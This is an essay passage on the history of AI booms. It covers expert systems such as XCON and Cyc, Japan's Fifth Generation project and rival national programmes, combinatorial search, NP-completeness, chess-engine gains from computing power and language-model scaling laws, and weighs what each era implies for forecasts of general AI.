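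Backward chaining suits diagnosis because it avoids many irrelevant questions. *Expert Systems Wall*, a museum text from 1985–86, describes one such program, which Campbell Soup developed with Texas Instruments for the cookers that sterilise its canned food. Forward chaining works better when all the facts are available at the start and the program has to build something from them.

Ordinary software can contain expert knowledge too. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program, which contains considerable knowledge about tax but can use it only in the way the programmer fixed in advance. If the tax rules were stored separately from the rest of the program, they could also be used to calculate how much an employee would save by claiming two more deductions.

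### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as collections of parts. A typical order had about 90 components, and customers often left out essential parts or chose incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production, and many attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a forward-chaining program to do the job, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. He later spoke on the 1984 panel that Drew McDermott chaired.

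In *R1*, John McDermott (1980) describes starting with five or six days of instruction and two manuals. After four months he had fewer than 200 rules about the task, enough to handle only the simplest orders. He spent another four months showing the results to specialists. When they found a mistake, he either corrected the rule responsible or split it into two, one for each situation it had failed to distinguish.

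Six experts then checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, XCON configured all 50 orders properly. By June 1980 it had 772 rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* gives a figure of 480, which counts only the rules about configuration. The rest held more general knowledge that XCON needed to use the configuration rules.

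XCON applied more than 1,000 rules to an average order. About three rules could follow any given rule, so the number of possible sequences was enormous, but XCON hardly ever had to try alternatives. At almost every step, the facts of the order were enough to identify a next step that would not need undoing. The one exception was arranging modules along a particular type of connection. XCON needed so little trial and error partly because of good luck in the choice of task, since a chess player or a mathematician often cannot tell whether a step was right until much later.

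The program kept growing after DEC took it over. The table combines McDermott's count with later counts from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| June 1980 | 772 |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules changed every year. These roughly 3,100 rules were four times as many as the whole program had in 1980. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was becoming harder to change, and DEC had developed a new rule language for writing its successor.

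Accounts of the savings differ. According to Haigh, DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON "and a related system". The textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes credits $40 million to R1 alone by 1986. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* gives $25 million, and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. The difference may come from the related system, which was possibly XSEL, a program that helped DEC's sales staff put orders together. All these figures probably come from DEC, which had reason to be proud of the project.

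By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a number Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a review by members of DEC's team. Even if each of them cost the company $200,000 a year, a generous estimate, the total would have been under $12 million a year, so XCON was almost certainly worth the money. Few other companies had a single task valuable enough to support a staff like that, and many that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it.

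### MYCIN and DuPont

Mycin, the program for diagnosing blood infections, also recommended drugs, and it had done well against doctors before the boom began. In a 1979 comparison by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. They rated 65% of Mycin's choices acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the five members of Stanford's medical faculty who took part. The test was fair, though ten cases is a small sample, and the low scores all round suggest that the judges disagreed with each other as well as with the program.

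Hospitals never adopted Mycin for routine use. Senator points out that solving medical diagnosis didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis is only a small part of their job. The same gap between doing a task and doing a job makes it hard to interpret the time horizons of today's models.

The chemical company DuPont took the opposite approach to DEC and built many small systems, some of which took one person about a month. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development by 1988, saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports 200 in use, with 2,000 expected by 1990. Ed Mahler, who ran the programme, attributed the growth to software cheap enough to run on personal computers.

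DuPont avoided most of DEC's maintenance problem because its systems were small, and a small system is easy to rewrite or throw away when it goes out of date. But DuPont kept every program narrow, and one program's rules were of no use in the next. The cheapest way to profit from expert systems was therefore to build narrow programs rather than general ones.

### Brittleness and the cost of knowledge

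Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Suppose a cleaner has closed a second valve further up the steam pipe. The cooker is too cool, the pressure is normal and the switch is set to open, so the program recommends replacing the first valve, which still works. An engineer would probably notice the closed valve, or at least wonder why the fault appeared just after the cleaner's visit. The program has no rule about cleaners and no general knowledge to make up for the missing rule.

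The remedy was to add the rule, but someone had to discover that it was missing and write it. Senator describes acquiring and representing this knowledge as the major cost of building an expert system. XCON's first eight months suggest that the cost could be reasonable where manuals existed and specialists could recognise a wrong answer on sight. It was much higher where experts relied on judgement they could not easily put into words. In either case, the program did not learn from the orders or patients it dealt with, so people had to revise its rules when circumstances changed.

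Adding rules also made later changes harder, because a new rule could match in situations that an older rule was supposed to handle. In the worst case, an engineer would have to check each new rule against all the others. The 772 rules of 1980 make about 298,000 pairs, and the 6,200 rules of 1987 make about 19 million, so eight times as many rules meant up to 65 times as many possible conflicts. The real number of conflicts must have been far lower, since most rules dealt with separate parts of the task, but the engineer still had to work out which rules a change might affect.

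T. Grandon Gill followed up the first wave of commercial systems in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995). He found that about a third were still thriving after five years, while companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. This usually happened because the developers left, users never accepted the system, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because the system failed technically or economically.

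Gill's findings count against the view that brittleness alone caused the decline of expert systems. But losing a developer does much more damage to a program that needs constant rewriting than to one that can run untouched for years, so some of what looks like bad management probably came from the method itself.

### Cyc

In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began the Cyc project, which aimed to reach generality by writing down enough knowledge. He wanted to give a reasoning program the everyday facts that expert systems lacked, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

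The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industrial consortium, funded Lenat's Cyc project. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from it. Those figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone and more likely describe the whole consortium. In 1995 Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken about one person-century of work since 1984, which 400 researchers would have completed in three months.

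Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987. Lenat had proposed a specific amount of work after which Cyc would start to learn for itself, but it never did. One reason Haigh gives is that a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to build. The project's later history gives little reason to think that more rules of the same kind would have been enough, although a supporter could still argue that 30 million are too few.

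### Was the boom about AGI?

Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs. A search for published forecasts of AGI by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated growth in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and none relied on the success of expert systems.

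Researchers turned to expert systems in the 1970s partly because building a general problem solver had proved difficult, and they openly accepted a more modest goal. The press was also more careful than its reputation suggests. A 1982 article in *Fortune* warned readers about the first-step fallacy and quoted Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying "We're being whipsawed by our history." He feared that romantic expectations would again lead to disappointment. In 1984 the same writer described expert systems as the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but thought they would outperform human experts only in a few very specialised applications.

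Some evidence points the other way. The 1982 article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook, since the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Cyc is harder to dismiss, because Lenat was aiming at general intelligence and a large consortium paid for it. The count of three forecasts is also uncertain. Muehlhauser warns that the collection consists largely of forecasts that were easy to find, and that people with different contacts might have found others.

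On balance he seems to be right. Cyc shows that some researchers hoped to build general intelligence from rules, but the companies buying expert systems wanted correct computer orders and fewer faulty cookers. Their disappointment is weak evidence about how often AGI forecasts fail, because hardly anyone had based such a forecast on expert systems.

### The verdict for 1984

| Test | Verdict for 1984 | Main evidence at the time |
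|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Narrow fail | Good results in several fields, but few systems in routine use |
| Pace | Fail | No measures fixed in advance that showed faster progress |
| Returns to inputs | Fail | More rules improved one system but did not help the next |
| Growth of inputs | Pass | New companies, corporate AI groups and government programmes |
| Paying use | Narrow pass | Companies such as DEC paying for systems they used |
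| Expert expectation | Fail | Leading researchers expected AGI to need new ideas |

Breadth is the hardest criterion to judge. *Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, 1982) already discussed diagnosis, monitoring and prediction as tasks for the method, and there were working programs in chemistry, geology and medicine. XCON had also succeeded where conventional software had failed, as the test requires. But an observer in 1984 would have needed several more such successes in unrelated fields, and most of the other well-known systems were still research projects.

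The failure on returns to inputs matters most for forecasting AGI. DEC had good reason to expect that more rules would let XCON handle more kinds of computer, and by 1984 XCON was configuring every VAX-11 built in the United States. But when DEC added XSEL, a closely related program for the same products, the company had to train another group of people to maintain it. If knowledge carried over so poorly within one company, there was little reason to think that a thousand expert systems would bring anyone closer to a general system.

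The maintenance problem was also visible at the time. Polit wrote in 1984 that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system nobody updated would quickly become obsolete. DEC was already putting its trainees through a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit admired XCON and thought AI was changing how companies did business, but he warned readers against inflated expectations.

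Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing was cheaper. If expert systems were the symbolic AI of the 1960s on better machines, the failures since 1956 were failures of the same method and should have counted in judging expert systems.

This argument is flawed because it would also have counted against AlexNet, which was an old design on faster chips. Old techniques sometimes start to work when they get more computing power. An observer in 1984 could reasonably have asked whether cheaper computing would keep making expert systems better. Lower computing costs made them faster and more affordable, but people still had to supply the knowledge, and their time was not getting cheaper.

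### Senator's comparison with language models

Senator finds several similarities between the expert-systems boom and the present one. Both rest on methods that capture human knowledge in a form a machine can use. Both drew many researchers and created demand for specialised hardware. Many early expert systems failed, and he cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing too.

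The expert systems boom was much smaller than the current AI boom. Nine papers at the 1982 AAAI conference had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles, while 264 at the 2025 conference mentioned large language models. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the second covers all AI.

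Most of these similarities concern how people behave in a boom. They help predict whether investors will be disappointed, but they have little bearing on the chance of AGI in a given year. The important difference for that question is how the system acquires its knowledge. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text instead of interviewing a specialist for each rule. A single model can also combine what it has learned about tax, medicine and computer parts in one answer. This removes the obstacle that made each expert system a separate project.

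The change has drawbacks, which Senator also describes. Specialists had checked XCON's rules, and anyone could read them, whereas internet text contains many errors and a model's weights are almost impossible to interpret. He lists the inability to learn as a key weakness of expert systems, and today's models still have difficulty learning from experience after training.

Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems; in realism, where expectations settle gradually and the technology finds its proper uses; or in what he calls explosion, where it transforms the world as the internet did. He hopes for realism, with language models becoming one more tool for software developers, much as rule-based processing eventually became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. That would be good for most users and many investors, but if progress towards AGI stopped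 there, a forecaster who had restarted the count in 2012 would still have been wrong to treat deep learning as a new regime.

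## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes it prompted

While American companies were buying expert systems, Japan's government was paying to develop a new kind of computer that would run such programs much faster. The Fifth Generation project started in 1982 and lasted 11 years. Other governments saw it as a threat and started their own programmes, so in 1984 public funding for AI was rising in Asia, North America and Europe.

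### What Japan set out to build

Engineers counted computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors and integrated circuits to the dense chips of the fourth generation. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted the fifth to differ in its whole design. Ordinary computers carried out one instruction at a time. The new machine would have many processors working in parallel, and its basic operation would be drawing a conclusion from stored knowledge.

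A committee planned the Fifth Generation project between 1979 and 1981, in well over 100 meetings. Kahaner's (1993) *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* condenses an account by Koichi Furukawa, a senior researcher on the project. The main target was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. The planners also wanted large knowledge bases and computers that people could operate using ordinary language.

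MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project. John McCarthy visited it and described it in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, had borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japan's leading computer companies for three years each.

MITI also wanted to improve Japan's reputation. Japanese computing had caught up with the West, and foreigners accused the country of living off imported ideas. The ministry therefore chose an openly risky project, published its results and invited foreign researchers to take part.

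### Logic programming

In most programming languages, the programmer writes the steps that the computer must carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known language of this kind. A very short program might contain two facts and a rule:

1. Ann is a parent of Ben.
2. Ben is a parent of Carla.
3. X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

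Suppose someone asks for a grandparent of Carla. Prolog matches the question with the rule, which sets Z to Carla and leaves two conditions to satisfy. It matches the first condition with the first fact, which sets X to Ann and Y to Ben. The second condition now requires Ben to be a parent of Carla, which matches the second fact, so the answer is Ann. Each match is one logical inference, so this answer took three.

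Prolog turns the backward chaining used in expert systems into a general programming language. With thousands of families in the program, it would try one parent after another and go back whenever a choice failed. Many of these choices do not depend on each other, so 1,000 processors could in principle try 1,000 of them at once.

In practice, the processors must all use the same value for any variable they share, such as Y, and undoing a wrong choice across many processors is slow. Prolog also gave programmers no way to describe several processes running side by side. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda therefore designed a language in which the computer commits to a rule as soon as the rule's opening test succeeds, and drops the alternatives. This language became the core of KL1, the project's main language. KL1 ran well on parallel machines, but it no longer searched through the alternatives automatically,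 which had been one of Prolog's attractions.

### Budget and results

MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 21 billion in the three after that. Average yearly spending rose from 2.7 billion yen in the first period to 7 billion in the last. MITI then added an eleventh year, at 3.6 billion yen, for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors, according to Michard (1992).

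The table compares the main aims with the results. It draws on ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* and on a 1993 American assessment by Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe. Feigenbaum, of Stanford University, was a pioneer of expert systems.

| Aim | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 processors | About 1,000 in total, across several machines |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 150 million |
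| One logic language linking hardware and software | KL1, with an operating system called PIMOS |
| Intelligent processing of knowledge | Demonstrations in law, genetics and other fields, none in regular use |

ICOT reported that its programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster in parallel than on a single processor. It also had a theorem prover and a system for legal reasoning. Feigenbaum and Shrobe thought ICOT's language, KL1, was excellent, but they found that the companies that had lent ICOT engineers were disenchanted. Customers had no steady supply of useful applications to buy, and KL1 was far from the mainstream.

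### Why few people used the machines

Special-purpose hardware was losing its advantage over ordinary hardware before the project ended. Clark (1992) told ICOT in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the newest Prolog compilers performed about as well on a $5,000 workstation as on the project's own single-processor machines. The workstation also ran all the standard Unix software. Makers of Lisp machines, American computers designed for AI programs, had already failed for the same reason.

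Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician, attributed the problem to timing in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). By the time engineers finish a specialised machine, he wrote, general-purpose machines have improved enough to make up for being unspecialised. According to the project's own figures, the inference speed of one of its processors quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improved at the same rate, a team that needed four years to build a specialised machine had to aim for more than six times the speed of the ordinary machines on sale when it started, just to match those on sale when it finished.

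ICOT's software suffered too, because it ran properly only on ICOT's machines. In 1993 MITI started a two-year follow-on project, partly to move KL1 to ordinary Unix computers.

Faster hardware would not have solved the other problem, which was the programs' lack of knowledge. If the family program lacks the fact that Ben is a parent of Carla, running it a million times faster will not help. Someone has to supply the fact, or the program has to learn it. McCarthy's own field was common sense, so he asked at ICOT who was working on it and was told "no-one".

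He concluded in late 1983 that building parallel logic machines was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful that ICOT could move computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because that required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. Both judgements proved correct when the results came in nine years later.

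The money lasted for the full term and beyond, so a funding cut cannot explain why the project missed its wider aims. Another possible explanation is that the researchers ran short of time. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced KL1, noted in his *Report* (1992) that the hardware and software had left little time to develop applications. But he thought it mattered more that ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting instead of leaving the job to people who needed them. More years of the same work would not have fixed that, and nothing in the plan gave the machines a way to acquire common sense.

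### The case for the project

Bibel considered the project an "outstanding success". It had shown that a single logical framework could be used to design both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought large gains. Tick (1992) reports in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers who summed up the project praised its vision and saw the lack of competitive hardware as its main failure.

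Most of these reviewers worked on logic programming, and several had visited ICOT or contributed ideas to it. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against two MITI officials, whom the speakers urged to keep ICOT open. The reviewers' praise is therefore weaker evidence than their criticisms, especially Shapiro's admission that the applications had shown logic programming to be practical but not superior.

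The benefit to Japanese research is easier to accept. The companies got back young engineers with experience of basic research, and Bibel's *Evaluation Report* says that Japanese scientists were presenting more work than ever in international journals and at conferences. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, considered the plan itself the most valuable part of the project. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* praised how Japan had gathered its experts, collected the best information from abroad and built a consensus.

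In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), the historian Colin Garvey questions the standard story on different grounds, pointing out that AI insiders wrote most histories of the field, usually from a narrowly American point of view. Americans had treated the Fifth Generation as a commercial attack, so they naturally judged it later as a failed product, but ICOT had not promised products. Fuchi told *Creative Computing* in 1984 that the project had produced no spin-off benefits and was not looking for any, since companies could pursue short-term gains themselves.

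This is a good correction to the idea that Japan tried to conquer the computer industry and lost, but it does less to show that the project achieved its wider aims. Shapiro's 1982 report, written when the project began, described its ultimate goal as systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. Whatever Americans had feared, demonstrations that nobody used fell short of that goal.

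### The responses abroad

In their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and warned that America would fall behind without a coherent effort to compete. Their tone was often military, and their magazine article of the same title opened with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems.

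The sums in the table are approximate.

| Programme | Size | Aims | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, a consortium of American companies | 400 researchers and over $500 million | Computer technology, including AI and Cyc | Began to break up by 1994 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA | $1 billion over ten years | Military uses of AI | Vehicle project dropped in 1987; DARPA turned to high-performance computing |
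| Alvey, in Britain | £350 million over five years | Chips, software, interfaces and knowledge-based systems | No successor on the same scale |
| ESPRIT, in the European Community | 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase | Joint research by companies and universities | Later phases ran until 1998 |

The MCC row uses Haigh's figures for Cyc for the whole consortium. Each of the government programmes cost more than the Japanese project that helped inspire it, but much of the money went on work other than AI. The textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes describes AI as one part of a broad effort at MCC, alongside chip design and research on human interfaces.

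DARPA made the most specific bet on AI. Its managers assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers, which the programme would also help develop. Their test case was the autonomous land vehicle, which had to detect the road, navigate and avoid obstacles without a driver. In a 1985 demonstration, it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly three kilometres an hour. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987.

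The vehicle needed more than faster computers. Its software had to recognise a road in changing light and shadow, and its designers could not write rules for every case. DARPA had also paid for work at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, where Pomerleau's neural network ALVINN later learned to steer from examples. Speech recognition, another part of Strategic Computing, made good progress. So the programme's record is better than the fate of its best-known project suggests. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to the programme's decline.

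The Japanese government stayed in computing, contrary to Drew McDermott's worst case. MITI followed the Fifth Generation project with one called Real World Computing, and Treleaven was struck by how similar its planning documents were to those of 1982.

### Government plans and rivalry between states

MITI's committee studied the question at length, but it produced a set of goals with little evidence that the method could reach them. This weakens the case for treating the programme as evidence of a new regime, even though government officials can consult the best experts and may know something that outsiders do not. McCarthy complained that the planners had not defined the level of intelligence they expected or the applications. He also warned that the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted, and he recalled that modern integrated circuits came from an approach the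 American government had declined to support in 1960.

The responses are weaker evidence still, because the governments were watching each other. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that Japan's announcement set off a global arms race in AI that lasted more than a decade. In such a race, a country may fund a method it doubts because it fears falling behind if its rival is right.

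Counting the programmes that Japan's plan prompted as independent evidence of a new regime can be misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer at the end of 1984 thinks there is a 25% chance that a new regime began in 1982. Suppose also that a government would start a large programme with 90% probability if the method were promising and 60% if it were not, since ambition and rivalry give it reasons in either case. News of Japan's plan raises the observer's estimate from 25% to 33%. If the observer treats Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT as three further independent judgements, the estimate rises to 63%.

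With a first-trial probability of 1/50 for the new regime and 1/300 for the old count, the chance of AGI by the end of 2004 is 11% before counting any of these programmes. Japan's plan alone raises it to 13%. Treating all four programmes as independent raises it to 20%, but most of that increase comes from counting the same alarm several times. The other three were partly imitations, but European politicians also wanted to share in the microcomputer revolution, so the right figure is between 13% and 20%, probably near the lower end.

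Rivalry can still matter to a forecast. If a method improves with more money and computing power, a race will supply both and bring AGI closer. But forecasters need evidence independent of the race that the method improves this way.

The same problem has returned with the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan. It argues that the story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's aims, and that some of the people promoting it want government contracts or looser regulation. Feigenbaum, who had helped found three AI companies, also had a commercial interest in the earlier alarm.

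### The verdict for 1984

| Test | Verdict for 1984 | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fail | Many planned applications, but no field in which logic programs had overtaken older methods |
| Pace | Fail | A target for machine speed, but none for performance on tasks |
| Returns to inputs | Fail | No evidence that more inferences per second gave better answers |
| Growth of inputs | Pass | Large new programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe |
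| Paying use | Fail | MITI paid for everything, and ICOT sought no customers |
| Expert expectation | Fail | McCarthy doubtful about common sense; even the book's enthusiasts mainly forecast better expert systems |

The verdict on pace is the easiest to dispute. The planners chose a measure in advance, inferences per second, and ICOT eventually reached the lower part of its target range. But this measures how fast a machine reasons, and nobody in 1984 had shown that a faster machine could diagnose more illnesses or understand more sentences.

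The Fifth Generation project passes only the test of growth in inputs, which every earlier boom also passed. Rapid growth in money and staff therefore cannot by itself distinguish a new regime from a false start.

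## Combinatorial explosion and scaling laws

Money and staff grew quickly in every boom, so a forecaster needs to know how much progress they produced. The strongest technical argument for a new regime is that deep learning makes better use of computing power than symbolic AI did. Symbolic programs faced a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grew faster than computers improved. Neural networks follow scaling laws, which predict how much performance will improve as models get larger. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because symbolic chess programs also improved predictably on faster computers.

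### How search explodes

A program that has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead faces b^d possible sequences. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,225 sequences after one move by each side and about 1.5 million after two. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar put the number at about 10¹²³ for a game of 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately.

The same formula shows how little a faster computer helps. Ten times the computing power lets a program examine ten times as many sequences, which increases its depth by:

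**1 / log₁₀ b**

In chess, ten times the computing lets a program look 1/1.54, or 0.65, of a move by one side further ahead. A robot with 1,000 possible actions at each step would gain only a third of a step. A million times the computing would let this robot look just two steps further ahead. Papert had suggested that a machine with a million times the capacity might succeed where those of the 1960s failed.

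Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of sequences a chess program must examine. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and sees that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies. If the program always tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of sequences from b^d to about b^(d/2), so ten times the computing lets it search 1.3 plies deeper instead of 0.65.

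According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs, could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980. In three minutes it could examine 29 million, enough to search 4.8 plies deep without pruning or 9.7 with perfect pruning, and it reached about eight.

Chess is a favourable case because its rules define every legal move. Outside games and microworlds, the branching factor b is usually larger, and often nobody can say what it is. The mathematician James Lighthill made combinatorial explosion central to his 1973 criticism of AI.

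### NP-completeness

A cleverer method might have avoided the explosion altogether. In 1971 Stephen Cook, of the University of Toronto, gave a strong reason to doubt that any method could do so in every case. He studied satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take this formula:

**(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)**

The formula is true if A and C are true and B is false. That answer is quick to check, but finding one may mean trying many combinations of true and false. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

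NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Cook proved that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems, including some in scheduling and packing, share this property. They are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists believe there is none.

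This mattered for theorem proving because checking a proof is easy and finding one can be hard. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is generally a problem of Cook's kind. Planning has the same difficulty, even on a table of blocks like SHRDLU's. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding some plan is easy, though, because the robot can put every block on the table and then build the required towers, which takes at most two moves per block.

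The difficulty often comes from insisting on the best answer, or on a method that works in every case. People cannot solve every case either, yet they plan journeys and prove theorems. NP-completeness applies to neural networks and human brains as much as to symbolic programs, so it cannot show that symbolic AI in particular was bound to fail.

### Hard in theory, workable in practice

Satisfiability has since become one of the successes of symbolic computing. Since the late 1990s, programs called SAT solvers have learned from contradictions. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it, adds a rule that forbids that combination, and jumps back to the choice responsible. One such rule can exclude an enormous number of cases. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and some of the formulas have millions of variables. The solvers still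 fail on certain much smaller formulas, as one would expect from Cook's result, but those formulas rarely come up in engineering.

Blum and Rivest proved that training a neural network is hard in the worst case too. But developers do not need perfect weights, and a large network usually has many sets of weights that are good enough.

Worst-case hardness therefore does not separate the two eras, since both kinds of method often avoid it. SAT solvers also show that the explosion was only part of symbolic AI's trouble. They made logical search much more powerful, but a person still has to express the problem in logic first. A lack of knowledge limited both expert systems and Japan's parallel machines, and even unlimited speed would not have fixed it.

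### Six decades of steady gains in chess

In the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling. This relationship roughly held over a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power.

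Chess programmers could plan with a rule relating search speed to playing strength. The team behind Deep Blue assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle, so the rule predicts a gain of about 620 points. Belle played at a level of roughly 2,300, which puts Deep Blue at about 2,900. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat in 1997, was rated about 2,800. The calculation is rough and ignores other improvements, but few predictions from the earlier booms were as accurate.

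Many AI researchers disliked relying on deeper search and were slow to accept the idea that it more than makes up for missing knowledge. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, describes the 1980 world championship, in which Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last programs that examined only selected moves. Belle won the play-off convincingly, and the survey treats this as perhaps the best evidence for the idea up to then.

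Knowledge still mattered, however. Guid and Bratko tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and found that how quickly the gains from deeper search shrank depended partly on how well a program judged positions. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but they also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. That suggests better programming contributed more than the remaining 12%. Computing power and programming improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

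The gains in chess did not carry over to other problems. Deep Blue's designers had built chess knowledge into its chips and its scoring of positions, so a faster Deep Blue would have been no better at translation. Even Go, another board game, needed a different approach. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, along with neural networks that picked out promising moves and judged positions.

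Learned judgement of this kind reduces b. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, so a program that considers them all can search 0.4 of a ply deeper with ten times the computing. If a network can narrow the choice to five moves, the same increase gains 1.4 plies. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly.

### Scaling laws for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens it predicted. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3.

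Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. They fitted three formulas for the loss, L:

- with N weights: **L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076**
- with D tokens of training text: **L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095**
- with C units of computing power: **L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050**

Each formula applies when the other inputs are not in short supply. One unit of computing is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Using ten times as much computing reduces the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

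The formulas described the models well over eight orders of magnitude of computing power. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas also conflicted beyond about 9 × 10²³ operations, where the third formula predicted a lower loss than the available data would allow. They suggested that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much computation, and models kept improving well past the supposed limit.

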